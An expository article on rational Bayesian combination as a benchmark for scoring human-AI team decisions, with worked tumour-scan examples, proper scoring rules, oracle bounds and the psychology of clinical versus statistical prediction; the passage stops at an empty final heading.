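# Rational Bayesian combination as an achievable benchmark for human-AI decisions

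## Decisions, signals and Bayesian updating

Rational Bayesian combination is a standard for scoring decisions people make with the help of AI. The standard is the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees the same information as the person, knows how reliable each source is, and combines everything by the rules of probability. It applies whenever a person and an AI system judge the same case, such as when a radiologist and an image classifier read the same scan, or a judge and a risk model assess the same defendant. The term "Bayesian" comes from Bayes' theorem, published in 1763, which gives the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence.

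A fair score compares a decision with the best one that the available information allowed. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) uses an umbrella to explain the problem with counting how often decisions match the truth instead. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast makes rain likely has made no mistake if it doesn't rain, because the forecast was the best information available and the choice fitted it. To work out the best choice that the forecast allowed, a researcher has to specify much that everyday talk of "good decisions" leaves vague.

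### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues, following statistical decision theory and information economics, define a decision problem as having five parts. Take a doctor and a classifier that both read a scan for a tumour. The *true state* is whether the patient has one, which nobody knows when the decision is made. A *signal* is anything the decision-maker can observe before deciding, such as features of the image, the doctor's first reading, the classifier's label, or a confidence report from either. The *action* is what the decision-maker does, in this case ordering a biopsy or sending the patient home. The *payoff* is the score the action earns given the true state. The simplest payoff is accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. But a missed tumour is worse than a needless biopsy, so suppose that a miss loses 2 points, a needless biopsy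 loses 1, and the two correct actions lose none. The *joint distribution* is how often each combination of signals and true state occurs. The ideal reasoner knows this distribution, but a real doctor has at best a rough sense of it from past cases.

The doctor who reads the scan need not be the person who decides. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three roles: a human recommender, an AI recommender, and a decision-maker who chooses between their recommendations. In a hospital, one doctor usually fills the first and third roles, but her first reading is still a signal, just as the classifier's label is.

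The payoffs determine how sure one has to be before acting. With the costs above, a biopsy is the better choice once the probability of a tumour passes one third, where the expected cost of a miss (2 × 1/3) equals that of a needless biopsy (1 × 2/3). In a flight-booking example from Hullman and colleagues, booking a punctual flight earns 0.5 and booking a delayed one loses 1, while passing up a punctual flight loses 0.5 and passing up a delayed one earns 0.8. The break-even point is about a 36% chance of delay. A traveller who turns down a flight with a 40% chance of delay has therefore chosen correctly, although the flight will probably leave on time. Someone who does not know the payoffs may think the traveller overcautious.

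### Bayes' rule in odds form

Before seeing any signals, the ideal reasoner has a *prior* probability of a tumour, which here is the share of such scans that show one. After seeing the signals, she uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a *posterior* probability. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% is odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and odds of 4 convert back to a probability of 4/(4 + 1) = 80%.

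posterior odds = prior odds × P(signal | tumour) / P(signal | no tumour)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. It measures how much more often the signal appears when there is a tumour than when there is none. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose that half of the scans show a tumour, so the prior odds are 1. The classifier is right on 80% of scans and the doctor on 70%, and each is equally accurate on scans with and without tumours. A "tumour" label then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 if it comes from the classifier and 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 if it comes from the doctor. Multiplying the two ratios requires assuming *conditional independence*, which means that, given the true answer, one party's judgment gives no information about the other's. For example, the doctor spots 70% of the tumours that the classifier catches and also 70% of those it misses.

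When both verdicts are "tumour", the odds of a tumour are 4 × 2.33 = 9.33, a probability of about 90%. When the classifier's label is "tumour" but the doctor reads the scan as clear, we divide by the doctor's ratio instead of multiplying, so the odds are 4/2.33 = 1.71, a probability of about 63%. Counting out 1,000 scans gives the same result, and the counts are the joint distribution for this problem.

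| Classifier | Doctor | Scans with a tumour | Scans without | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tumour | tumour | 280 | 30 | 90% |
| tumour | clear | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| clear | tumour | 70 | 120 | 37% |
| clear | clear | 30 | 280 | 10% |

Real readers often break the independence assumption, for instance by stumbling over the same blurry images, and then the 90% is too high.

The doctor's judgement does not improve accuracy here. When she and the classifier disagree, the odds still favour the classifier, so the ideal reasoner always gives the classifier's answer and gets 800 of 1,000 scans right, the same as the classifier alone. Her judgement does help the reasoner assign confidence: the 620 answers on which she and the classifier agree deserve 90% confidence, and the other 380 only 63%. Whether this information is useful depends on the payoff.

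The even prior matters too. If only one scan in ten shows a tumour, the prior odds are 1/9, and a "tumour" label from the same classifier raises them to 4/9, a probability of 31%. The classifier is still right on 80% of all scans. Accuracy alone therefore does not tell a decision-maker how far to trust a particular answer, and experimenters often forget this. Hullman and colleagues describe an invented but typical study in which participants learn that a flight-delay model is 80% accurate and see a figure labelled "the model's confidence in its prediction". They are not told how often flights run late, or whether the confidence figure takes account of which answer the model gave. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the best action from this information. Hullman and colleagues also reviewed 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices,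 but only 10 of those 39 had given participants a well-defined problem in at least one condition. The other 29 may have been measuring how people guess at missing information.

### Calibration and proper scoring rules

Many signals are themselves probabilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Of all the scans to which a calibrated classifier assigns an 80% chance of a tumour, 80% turn out to have one. Calibration alone doesn't make a signal useful, since in the half-and-half pool above, a machine that gave 50% for every scan would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell patients apart. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes the same point about weather forecasts that repeat the historical record for the date. These are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, the concentration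 of the forecast on a few outcomes.

A *proper scoring rule* assigns payoffs to probability reports so that no report has a higher expected payoff than the probability the forecaster actually believes. It is *strictly* proper if every other report has a lower expected payoff. The best known is the Brier score, which in its simplest form is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the report and the outcome (1 if the tumour is there, 0 if not). A doctor who believes the probability is 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%.

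Many natural-looking scoring rules fail the test. For example, a rule could give the forecaster a score equal to the probability she assigned to what happened. A doctor who believes 70% would then expect 0.58 for an honest report and 0.70 for claiming certainty, so she would do better by exaggerating. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because reports of 51% and 99% both count as "tumour" and get the same score. This is why it showed no gain from the second reader. The Brier score does show a gain in the example of the 1,000 scans, where the ideal reasoner's average penalty is 0.160 with the classifier's label alone and 0.143 with the doctor's reading as well.

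### Why an extra signal cannot hurt an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner never expects to lose by looking at one more free signal, because she can always ignore it. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the full proof, which he takes from a 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good and traces back to two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. If the reasoner has to act now, she picks the single action with the best total over everything the signal might have shown. If she may look first, she picks the best action for each possible result separately and then adds up. The second sum cannot be smaller, since the action that wins overall is still open to her under every result. Writing g(k, a) for the probability of result k times the expected payoff of action a given k, the whole theorem is

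Σₖ maxₐ g(k, a) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ g(k, a),

and the two sides differ only if the signal might change what she does.

The biopsy costs illustrate this. Of the 500 scans that the classifier labels as clear, 100 hide a tumour. Without the doctor, the best choice is to send all these patients home, which costs 200 points, compared with 400 for biopsying them all. On the 190 of these scans where the doctor sees a tumour, biopsies cost 120 points and sending the patients home would cost 140. Sending the other 310 home costs 60, so the total drops from 200 to 180. Her reading changes no decisions on the scans that the classifier labels as tumours, because even when she sees no tumour, the chance of one is 63%, high enough to justify a biopsy. The doctor is less accurate than the classifier and could not improve its accuracy, but her reading saves 20 points per 1,000 scans when misses cost more than false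 alarms.

The guarantee holds only on average. Of those 190 extra biopsies, 120 are needless, and the patients who have them would have been better off if nobody had asked the doctor.

Signals can also be worth more together than separately. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define a signal's value as the most that its optimal use could reduce expected loss. They prove that an AI's value on top of what the human knows can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards. Their example of a large multiple is a rare disease that neither the physician nor the AI alone can diagnose confidently enough to justify treatment. The one-in-ten pool is a mild version of this. Without signals, the most accurate policy is to answer "clear" every time, which is right on 900 scans in 1,000. A "tumour" verdict raises the probability of a tumour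 to only 31% if it comes from the classifier alone, or 21% if it comes from the doctor alone, so neither reader alone can improve on that policy. When both say "tumour", the probability is 51%, and answering "tumour" on those scans raises the number of correct answers to 902.

Skyrms points out that the proof assumes looking is free and does not disturb the thing looked at. As an example of looking that does disturb it, he cites an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who is supposed to keep a match dry, lights it to make sure it is. The proof also assumes the reasoner is certain that she will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action. Real people do not always meet this last condition. Amin and colleagues show that someone who treats an AI's recommendation as independent evidence, when it partly rests on facts she has already counted, can decide worse with an informative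 recommendation than without one.

### Complementary performance

Most research on human-AI teams has looked for *complementary performance*, which *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) defined as a team being more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. It is a yes-or-no property. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) formalizes it as the team's loss being strictly lower, by any amount, than the smaller of the two separate losses.

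*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares two tasks from a single experiment with one interface and one pool of participants. In classifying images of birds, the AI alone scored 73%, people alone 81%, and people with the AI 90%, which is complementary performance. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI raised people's score on the reviews by 14 points, but they still scored 4 points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better judges overall are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the pattern across the 106 experiments they pooled. On average, teams outperformed both humans and AI alone when the humans were stronger, and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

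Across those experiments, human-AI teams did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, with a Hedges' g (the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of −0.23. Most of the systems were older, non-generative ones. For generative AI, the same three researchers now run an automated review in which AI agents find the papers and extract the numbers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Teams beat humans alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of the two parties by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage. Picking the better party after the results are in also slightly overstates its performance, since the higher score in a small experiment is partly due to luck.

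Even so, a shortfall of that size reflects how people used their signals. An ideal reasoner who knew the joint distribution would do at least as well on average as the better party, because she could follow that party in every case. Guo and colleagues call her score the rational benchmark.

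## How the achievable benchmark differs from a perfect referee

Guo and colleagues base their rational benchmark on an ideal reasoner, a referee who chooses between the human's answer and the AI's. She sees a signal, v, made up of the features of the case (x), the human's answer (yᴴ) and the AI's answer (yᴬᴵ). Her payoff, S, is what her chosen answer earns given the true state, y.

### Baseline, benchmark and oracle bound

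A referee who cannot look at individual cases can only pick one party and follow it every time. The best she can do is the *rational baseline*,

R∅ = maxₐ E[S(yᵃ, y)],

where a is either the human or the AI and E is the average over all cases. This is simply the higher of the two solo scores. A referee who does see the signals can follow the AI on one case and the human on the next. She needs a rule, a(v), that picks a party for every possible signal, and the score of the best such rule is the *rational benchmark*,

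R = max over rules a(·) of E[S(yᵃ⁽ᵛ⁾, y)].

The difference, Δ = R − R∅, is the *value of rational complementation*, the most that combining the two parties can add.

Research on reliance usually asks people to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. That is how a third, perfect referee would behave, one who picks the right answer whenever either party has it. Her score is the *oracle bound*,

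O = E[maxₐ S(yᵃ, y)].

The three formulas average the same payoffs and differ only in whether the referee chooses before seeing anything, after seeing the signals, or after seeing the truth. Therefore, R∅ ≤ R ≤ O. The perfect referee is an ideal reasoner with one extra signal, the truth.

### A worked example

In the same half-and-half pool of scans as before, the classifier is right on 80% and the doctor on 70%, but both now also report their confidence. The classifier is "sure" on half of the scans, where it is right 95% of the time, and "unsure" on the other half, where it is right 65% of the time. The doctor is also sure on half of the scans, and is right on 85% of those and 55% of the rest. The classifier's confidence and mistakes are independent of the doctor's, so out of 8,000 scans, 2,000 fall into each of the four combinations of confidence levels.

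| Classifier | Doctor | Both right | Only classifier right | Only doctor right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sure | sure | 1,615 | 285 | 85 | 15 |
| sure | unsure | 1,045 | 855 | 55 | 45 |
| unsure | sure | 1,105 | 195 | 595 | 105 |
| unsure | unsure | 715 | 585 | 385 | 315 |
| All scans | | 4,480 | 1,920 | 1,120 | 480 |

The referee's choice matters only on the 3,040 scans where exactly one party is right. If she sees only the two answers, she knows that the parties disagree but not which row the scan is in. Over all the rows, the classifier is right in 1,920 of the disagreements and the doctor in 1,120, so she always follows the classifier and gets 6,400 scans right, or 80%, the same as the baseline.

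If she also sees the classifier's confidence, she can separate the top two rows from the bottom two. When the classifier's confidence is high, it is right in 1,140 of the disagreements and the doctor in 140. When its confidence is low, it is right in 780 and the doctor in 980, so she should follow the doctor. This gives 6,600 correct answers. If she sees the doctor's confidence as well, she can tell that the doctor is right more often only in the third row. In the fourth row neither is very reliable, but the classifier is right more often. Following the doctor only in the third row gives her 6,800 correct answers.

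| What the referee sees | Baseline | Benchmark | Value of rational complementation | Oracle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers | 80% | 80% | 0 points | 94% |
| Answers and the classifier's confidence | 80% | 82.5% | 2.5 points | 94% |
| Answers and both confidences | 80% | 85% | 5 points | 94% |

Adding confidence reports changes the achievable benchmark but not the oracle bound, which depends only on how often both parties are wrong. The benchmark is defined for a particular set of signals, not for a particular doctor and classifier. To make this explicit, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) write it as R(V), where V is the set of signals, in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*.

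A team score therefore means little until we know what information the team had. Suppose a doctor working with the classifier gets 82% of scans right. If she had only the two answers, she has beaten the benchmark and must have used information it doesn't count. If she also saw the classifier's confidence, she has captured 80% of the available gain (2 points of 2.5). If the benchmark also counts her own confidence, she has captured 40%. Against the oracle bound, she has captured 14% in all three cases, which looks like a poor result.

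Some added information doesn't change the benchmark. Guo and colleagues point out that an explanation of the AI's answer is derived from the case features and the answer, so it can't change the choice of an ideal referee who already has both. The same holds for the classifier's confidence if software computes it from the scan. In the example, the confidence added 2.5 points only because the referee did not have the scans. Real doctors can't work out a classifier's confidence by looking at a scan, so showing it to them may help even when it wouldn't help an ideal referee.

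### How much a task leaves to gain

The value of rational complementation also shows whether an experiment could have found complementary performance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which people with AI help judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was consistently the better judge, and the rational benchmark was only marginally above the baseline. Even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from the human answers, so the study was unlikely to find complementary performance.

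Guo and colleagues found the opposite in the law-school admission questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where the experimenters had made the AI about as accurate as the people. The teams beat the baseline in every condition, which counts as complementary performance, but they achieved only a small part of the gain possible under the benchmark. The method used for both estimates tends to put the benchmark too high, which makes the first finding more secure and the second less so, although a more cautious method led to the same conclusions.

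### What is wrong with grading by the answer key

In the worked example, an ideal referee who sees both confidences still scores 9 percentage points below the oracle bound. The gap consists of 720 scans on which the party less likely to be right turned out to be correct. The referee followed the classifier on 525 of them and the doctor on 195. A researcher who grades by outcome would record 525 cases of over-reliance and 195 of under-reliance, even though the referee made the best possible choice every time. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Guo and colleagues cite, call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by who was more likely to be right given what the person could know.

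The oracle bound also rises with lucky guesses. If a coin flip replaced the doctor on a yes-or-no question, it would be right on half of the scans that the classifier gets wrong, so the oracle bound would be 90%. With ten coins it would be 99.98%. The rational benchmark would stay at 80%, because coin flips carry no information about the scans. A high oracle bound can therefore mean that the two parties have different strengths, or only that one of them is guessing.

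### When the answer may be a new one

So far the referee has had to pick one of two answers, but real decision-makers often have more options. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes that in a task with several possible answers, a team may settle on one that neither party first proposed. Suppose a patient has one of three diseases, all equally likely beforehand. The doctor gives 50% to A, 40% to C and 10% to B. The classifier gives 50% to B, 40% to C and 10% to A. If the two opinions are conditionally independent, multiplying them and rescaling gives C a probability of 62%, and A and B 19% each. A referee limited to the two top answers, A and B, has to choose a disease with a 19% chance, while an ideal reasoner who may combine the opinions freely would choose C.

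Even on yes-or-no questions, the restriction can matter when the parties agree. Suppose that only one scan in twenty shows a tumour, and that the classifier and doctor are right on 80% and 70% of scans as before, with no confidence reports. When both say "tumour", the probability of a tumour is still only 33%. The restricted referee must answer "tumour" anyway, and gets 921 of 1,000 scans right. A free reasoner answers "clear" every time, whatever the parties say, and gets 950 right, which is more than the perfect referee's 940 (the oracle bound).

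The free version of the benchmark also measures gains from a different baseline. In the 2025 paper, the baseline R(∅) is the payoff of the best single action for someone with no signals, here 95% for always answering "clear". In the 2024 paper, the rational baseline is the score of the better party, here 80%. The restricted referee's 92.1% is 12.1 points above the 2024 baseline but 2.9 points below the 2025 one. Published figures for "the value of information" are comparable only if they use the same baseline.

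A real person can beat the restricted benchmark by giving a new answer or by using private information. The benchmark covers only the signals the researcher recorded. For example, a doctor who has talked to the patient may know something that appears neither in the recorded features nor in her first reading.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives counts that show how often people's final answers match neither their own first answer nor the AI's. The paper collects seven clinical studies, five of them with simulated AI systems, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. Its counts of who was right can also be used to calculate an oracle bound for each study.

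| Study | Final answers | Clinician alone | AI alone | Clinician with AI | Oracle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 1,548 | 76% | 80% | 77% | 95% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 840 | 59% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| Spinal X-ray | 288 | 79% | 78% | 88% | 95% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 5,149 | 73% | 83% | 78% | 93% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 4,480 | 78% | 81% | 80% | 90% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 4,336 | 83% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
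| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 10,580 | 77% | 73% | 80% | 87% |

On 2,701 of the 27,221 final answers, the clinician's first diagnosis and the AI's were both wrong. The clinician still reached the right diagnosis on 316 of these (12%), which no referee limited to the two answers could do. Clinicians also abandoned a correct diagnosis on 278 of the 17,493 answers where both had been right, leaving a net gain of 38 answers. Some of the 316 may come from a useful second look at the case and others from wavering, but the counts don't separate the two. In these studies, almost all of the teams' gains and losses came from how they settled disagreements.

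The human-AI teams beat both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in the three studies where the clinicians were stronger than the AI, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found across their 106 experiments. The teams did not reach the oracle bound in any study. The table omits the rational benchmark because counts of right and wrong answers do not show what the clinicians could have known about each case.

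### Average or case by case

In *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Andrea Ferrario compares two standards that a team might have to beat. The rational baseline is the performance of whichever party is better on average, while the oracle bound is the performance of the better answer on every case. He proves that the oracle bound is never easier to beat, and that the two coincide only if one party does at least as well as the other on every case.

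Two of his examples, with losses in arbitrary units, show how much the results of the two standards can differ. In one, the better party has an average loss of 2 and the team has an average loss of 1, which counts as complementarity under the average standard. But on every case one of the two parties has a loss of 0, and the team does worse than that party each time. In the other example, the team follows the right party on every case and has no loss. Its gain is 2 under the average standard but zero under the case-by-case standard, because it never improves on an answer that one of the parties already had.

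More generally, a team that always picks one of the answers on offer can never beat the oracle bound, however well it picks. In yes-or-no tasks scored on probabilities, the same is true of a team whose final probability always lies between the two it started from. For example, if a doctor puts the probability of a tumour at 70%, a classifier puts it at 80%, and the tumour is present, the average of 75% scores worse than the classifier's 80%. Ferrario shows that a team can escape this limit by averaging the two log-odds and multiplying the result by a factor greater than one. With equal weights and a factor of 2, his rule is the Bayesian multiplication of odds from the previous section, which turns 70% and 80% into 90%.

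A combined probability more extreme than both the doctor's and the classifier's helps on some cases and hurts on others. If the doctor is always 70% confident in their verdict and the classifier 80% in its own, the oracle's average Brier penalty in the half-and-half pool is 0.074, about half of the ideal reasoner's 0.143. In Ferrario's simulations, too, a few cases in which the rule was confidently wrong could cancel many small gains.

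Numerical estimates are easier to improve by combining. If a house is worth 300,000 and the two estimates are 280,000 and 330,000, the midpoint of 305,000 is better than either. This works only if the errors point in opposite directions on enough cases. For squared error, Ferrario also shows that switching between the two standards changes the score to beat but not the best way to weight the estimates.

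Ferrario regards both standards as legitimate. He recommends the case-by-case one for medicine, courts and other settings where single errors matter, because an average can hide cases in which someone had a better answer. The concern is reasonable, but a doctor still can't be certain of the right answer when the stakes are high. If missing a tumour is terrible, the payoff should reflect that, which changes the rational benchmark. This benchmark lies between Ferrario's two standards because it demands more than beating the better party on average without demanding knowledge that nobody has.

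### What the oracle bound is good for

The oracle bound is more useful for planning than for grading. Since the perfect referee is an ideal reasoner with the answer key, O − R is the most that any further signal could add if the final answer must come from one of the two parties. In the example with both confidences, a better explanation or interface could add at most 9 points. The bound is also easy to calculate, because a researcher only needs to count how often both parties are wrong.

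*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared a perfect referee, which picks the right answer whenever either party has it, with simple rules that choose according to how confident each party is. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and lay people recruited online answered 952 test questions on general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. On 8.9% the people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect referee would score 77.8%, the oracle bound. The best simple rule scored 69.3%, which is less than a twentieth of the possible gain, and the study was too small to distinguish that from no gain.

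The rational benchmark for this task is probably between 69.3% and 77.8%. Confidence was a weak signal, and on the questions about deception the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. But the type of question is also a signal. On one set, people did well when a single search could settle the question, and the model did better when it took several steps. On another, people caught social manipulation and the model caught technical threats. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns after the fact, so it is unclear whether a rule based on them would work on new questions. Part of the 8.9% is also luck, since many of the questions were multiple-choice. On the other 22.2% of the questions, both the people and the model were wrong, so choosing better between them would not have helped.

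## Statistical models of judges, from Meehl to the lens model

Psychologists were comparing human judgment with formulas decades before anyone compared neural networks with radiologists. The work grew out of a dispute over whether experts could beat simple arithmetic. In the course of it, psychologists worked out how to separate the information a judge has from the way she uses it, which makes an achievable benchmark possible.

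### Clinical and actuarial prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would offend again. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the two methods by how they turn data about a person into a prediction. In clinical prediction, someone thinks the case over informally, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In mechanical or actuarial prediction, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the prediction, so everyone who enters the same data gets the same result. Grove and Meehl report that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in each of the roughly 20 comparisons available in 1954.

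By 1996 there were 136 such studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the clinicians were clearly better in 8, and the two were about even in the other 64. William Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis in 2000 and put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%. A separate 2006 meta-analysis of mental health practitioners drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. In the 48 from the most rigorous studies, statistical methods were 13% more accurate. The formulas' advantage is therefore modest, and clinicians often do as well, but it extends across many fields. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) lists ten areas where statistical prediction was better, including bankruptcy and how long patients live.

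Grove and Meehl attribute the eight exceptions partly to chance and partly to the clinicians having received more data than the formula. A clinician who beats the formula with extra data has shown that the data are useful, but not that she combined them well. Testing that requires comparing her with the best rule for the same signals, and many of the early studies did not hold the signals constant.

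They also tended to leave out the payoff. A systematic review of diagnostic rules in medicine found that they rarely did better than doctors' judgment. The rules and the doctors usually made different trade-offs between ruling the disease out in more patients and missing fewer cases, probably because they used different thresholds for a positive diagnosis. Which is better then depends on the payoff.

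In a 1966 review of 45 studies, Jack Sawyer extended Meehl's distinction by separating the method of gathering data from the method of combining them. An interviewer's impression of a patient is gathered clinically, but a formula can combine it with test scores. Sawyer found that formulas combined data better than people did, however the data were gathered, and that the best predictions came from a formula that used both test scores and human impressions.

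### The lens model equation

Sawyer's distinction leaves open how much of a judge's error comes from poor information, how much from weighing it badly and how much from weighing it differently from day to day. The psychologist Egon Brunswik had supplied a framework for this question in 1952. He pictured a set of observable cues standing, like a lens, between the judge and what she is judging. The cues relate to the truth on one side and to her judgment on the other, and she does well if the two sets of relations match.

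Suppose a doctor estimates how many millimetres a tumour will grow in a year. The cues are its size, its density and the raggedness of its edge. A researcher who has many scans, the doctor's estimates and the eventual growth can fit two linear formulas, each a weighted sum of the same three cues. One formula predicts the actual growth and the other predicts the doctor's estimate. Ledyard Tucker showed in 1964 that the correlation between her estimates and the truth, r, then breaks down exactly into

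r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

A correlation is 1 when two quantities have a perfect increasing linear relation and 0 when they have no linear relation. All the terms on the right are also correlations. Rₑ and Rₛ have nothing to do with the rational benchmark R.

| Term | What it measures | The doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Rₑ, predictability | How closely the first formula fits the actual growth | 0.80 |
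| Rₛ, consistency | How closely the second formula fits the doctor's estimates | 0.80 |
| G, matching | How closely the predictions of the two formulas agree | 0.90 |
| C, the residual term | How closely the errors of the two formulas agree | 0.10 |

The first part of the equation gives 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576, and the second gives 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.036, so the doctor's estimates correlate 0.61 with the truth. The equation has two parts because the estimates and the truth each split into a piece that the cues explain linearly and a leftover that has no linear relation to them. The first part measures agreement through the cues, and the second measures agreement between the leftovers.

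C shows whether the judge knows something that the linear formula lacks. Suppose the doctor notices that some patients are losing weight, which isn't among the three cues, and raises her estimates for them. If those tumours do grow faster than the first formula predicts, her departures from her own formula line up with its errors, and C is positive. If her departures come only from moods and slips, C is about zero. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, point out that C can also be positive because the judge uses the cues in a nonlinear way. A doctor may know, for example, that density is a bad sign only in small tumours. C therefore always depends on the formula used, and it would shrink if a more flexible model learned this pattern from the same cues, even though the doctor's knowledge hadn't changed.

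The equation also yields a small version of the value of rational complementation. If the researcher adds the doctor's estimate to the first formula as a fourth input, the share of the variation in growth that the formula explains rises from Rₑ² to

Rₑ² + (1 − Rₑ²) · C².

With C = 0.10, adding the doctor's estimates to the formula raises the share of variance explained only from 64% to 64.4%, even though her estimates are useful on their own. With C = 0.40, the share would reach 69.8%. The payoff here is squared error, and the formula is more accurate than the doctor. This result is a lower bound on the rational benchmark, because an ideal reasoner could combine the same signals in ways a weighted sum cannot.

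The lens model still lacks some things that a benchmark needs. Correlation ignores constant errors, so adding 10 mm to every one of a doctor's tumour estimates would leave her r unchanged. Karelaia and Hogarth note that correlation also implies an equal penalty for overestimates and underestimates, which may not suit real decisions. C is a single number for the whole set of cases, so it may show that the doctor has useful private knowledge, but not on which scans she has it, which a referee choosing between her and a classifier would want to know.

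Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model results from 78 papers published between 1954 and 2006. Their working paper covers 259 task environments and almost 320,000 judgments, though the version published in 2008 covers 249 environments. On average r was 0.55, G was 0.81, Rₑ was 0.79, Rₛ was 0.80 and C was only 0.05. C was low partly because in many laboratory studies the experimenter generated the outcome from the cues, so there was nothing else for a judge to know, and Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero when such papers did not report it. Where the judges were experts, C averaged 0.17.

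### Replacing judges with models of themselves

Judgmental bootstrapping, as Armstrong (2001) describes it in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, means regressing an expert's forecasts on the information she used, then applying the resulting equation in her place. In many studies, the equation's forecasts were better than the expert's.

The best-known demonstration is Lewis Goldberg's study of 1970. He had 29 clinicians, some of them still in training, judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on a long personality questionnaire. He then fitted a linear formula to each clinician's judgments. The clinicians' judgments correlated 0.28 with the patients' diagnoses on average, and the formulas' predictions correlated 0.31. Goldberg used no correct diagnoses in fitting the formulas, so they captured only how each clinician tended to use the scores.

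The lens model equation explains how this is possible. A formula applies its weights in the same way every time, so its consistency, Rₛ, is 1. This removes the second part of the equation and leaves r = G · Rₑ. For the doctor estimating tumour growth, that is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the doctor herself. The formula doesn't use her knowledge of the patients' weight loss, but it also removes her inconsistency, which lowered her accuracy more than that knowledge raised it.

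She would beat her own formula only if C were high enough to outweigh this, which in her case means above 0.40. For a judge with the average values that Karelaia and Hogarth found, C would have to exceed about 0.35, but the actual average was 0.05. They estimate that the judges' formulas have an average correlation with the truth of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The difference is smaller for experts. Their average values give a break-even C of about 0.23, and their actual C was 0.17, so their formulas' correlation with the truth is only about 0.02 higher than their own.

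A judge can therefore have low consistency without being careless. If the doctor responded to weight loss the same way every time, Rₛ would still fall below 1, because the formula for her estimates has no input for weight loss. Only C can separate private knowledge from noise, and calculating it requires the true outcomes.

In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), Colin Camerer worked out when the method should succeed. Combining the algebra with plausible values for the terms, he concluded that bootstrapping will improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. People can therefore use it where they cannot check its results because the outcome is missing or vague, such as the quality of a job applicant whom the firm never hired. If good records of outcomes exist, a researcher would do better to fit a formula to the outcomes directly.

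Karelaia and Hogarth find that the formula gains more when the outcome is more predictable and the judge less consistent. It gains less when judges have expertise or a chance to learn the task, and when they have to find the cues for themselves. They add that G · Rₑ is an estimate from averages, and that a proper test would apply the formulas to new cases. Armstrong cites supporting field evidence from three studies in which bootstrapping improved companies' production decisions.

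Bootstrapping sets a lower standard than the rational benchmark. It shows what a judge could achieve with the weights she already uses if she were perfectly consistent. It doesn't correct the weights, and it discards any signal that the researcher didn't record.

### Improper linear models

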